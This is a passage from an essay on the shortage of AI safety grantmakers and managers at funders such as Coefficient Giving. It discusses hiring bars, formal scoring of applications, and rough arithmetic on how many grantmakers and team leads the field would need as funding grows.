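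The critic sent the essay to the five funders before publishing it, and he says their corrections did not affect his main point. Individual grantmakers had already replied to him about scoring. One feared that applicants would chase the targets, for example by arranging pointless meetings. Another wrongly claimed that no functional fund in the world had formal criteria, though the critic could link to several that did. A third had once hoped to estimate how much risk each grant removed, but had decided this was too difficult and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on judgement.

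A year later, Muehlhauser came closest to answering the question about experience when he wrote that his colleagues had made hundreds of AI safety grants since 2015 and had learned from the results. That experience is relevant, and probably more useful than a career in health or education grants for picking a research agenda. But it doesn't show that they know the best way to handle 1,000 applications, which older foundations have had to learn.

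If the critic is right, funders could relieve their shortage by recruiting experienced programme officers, much as safety organisations might recruit managers from other industries. Some experienced grantmakers are willing to help. For example, a reader with decades of experience in making and administering grants commented on Muehlhauser's post, offering to help design a training course. Such people would be most useful for sorting applications and running renewals. Muehlhauser most wanted help with deciding which organisations ought to exist, which requires much more knowledge of AI safety.

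### The same shortage one level up

Coefficient Giving received more than 1,500 applications for ten or more posts in the 2026 hiring round that Muehlhauser advertised. One rejected applicant concluded that the bottleneck was imaginary. Another reader asked why Coefficient Giving didn't hire the runner-up.

Muehlhauser answered that it sometimes did, but that it wouldn't hire anyone below its bar, partly because "managers' time is also scarce". He also wrote that recent graduates could do well as grantmakers, but that the team could take on only so many before it needed more experienced managers. Hazell likewise said that Coefficient Giving had little trouble attracting bright young applicants but lacked people with perhaps six or more years' experience who could manage others, set a strategy and build a team. A busy manager can check a researcher's paper before anyone else reads it, but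 finds it harder to catch a junior grantmaker's bad judgement quickly. Coefficient Giving has also advertised for a chief of staff to help its AI governance team grow, and safety organisations find that post among the hardest to fill.

So the shortage of grantmakers is largely a shortage of managers at funders, and the objection supports the claim it was meant to refute. Still, a shortage of managers doesn't justify every empty post. Suppose a manager supervises four grantmakers who each direct $30 million a year. A weaker fifth would also direct $30 million, but would take up so much of the manager's attention that the others would each direct 10% less. The team would gain $30 million and lose $12 million, so hiring the fifth is worthwhile unless it slows the others by more than 25%. The calculation leaves out bad grants, which could do real harm, and assumes that the weaker person's good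 grants are as good as anyone's. But it suggests that a hiring bar that leaves tens of millions of dollars idle is higher than managers' time alone would justify.

Coefficient Giving may have hired too slowly, and Hazell thought it probably had. Its programme staff working on catastrophic risks doubled between 2019 and 2022 and, by his quick count, grew by another factor of 2 to 2.5 by 2025. At that rate of 26% to 36% a year, it could have promoted enough senior staff without much difficulty if it had hired juniors early enough. It has begun to train junior grantmakers. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a fellowship in which they help lead investigations and develop new projects.

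Funders can also spend money without new managers. They can make larger grants, pay outside reviewers, use temporary recommenders as SFF does, or pass money to smaller funders. Austin, a reader of Hazell's, wondered how many grantmakers the field would need if funding tripled every year. That depends heavily on how much money each one can direct. If donors gave $6 billion a year, the field would need 200 grantmakers directing $30 million each, but only 60 directing $100 million each. Hazell's estimate of the current number of grantmakers goes up to 60.

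The organisations that received the money would need far more managers than the funders would need grantmakers. If half of the $6 billion paid for staff at $300,000 each, including overheads, it would support 10,000 people. With one lead for every six others, they would need about 1,400 leads. Even on the higher estimate, funders would need 140 to 170 more grantmakers. Some of the best candidates would suit both jobs, since Hazell particularly wanted people with technical safety skills to consider grantmaking instead of research.
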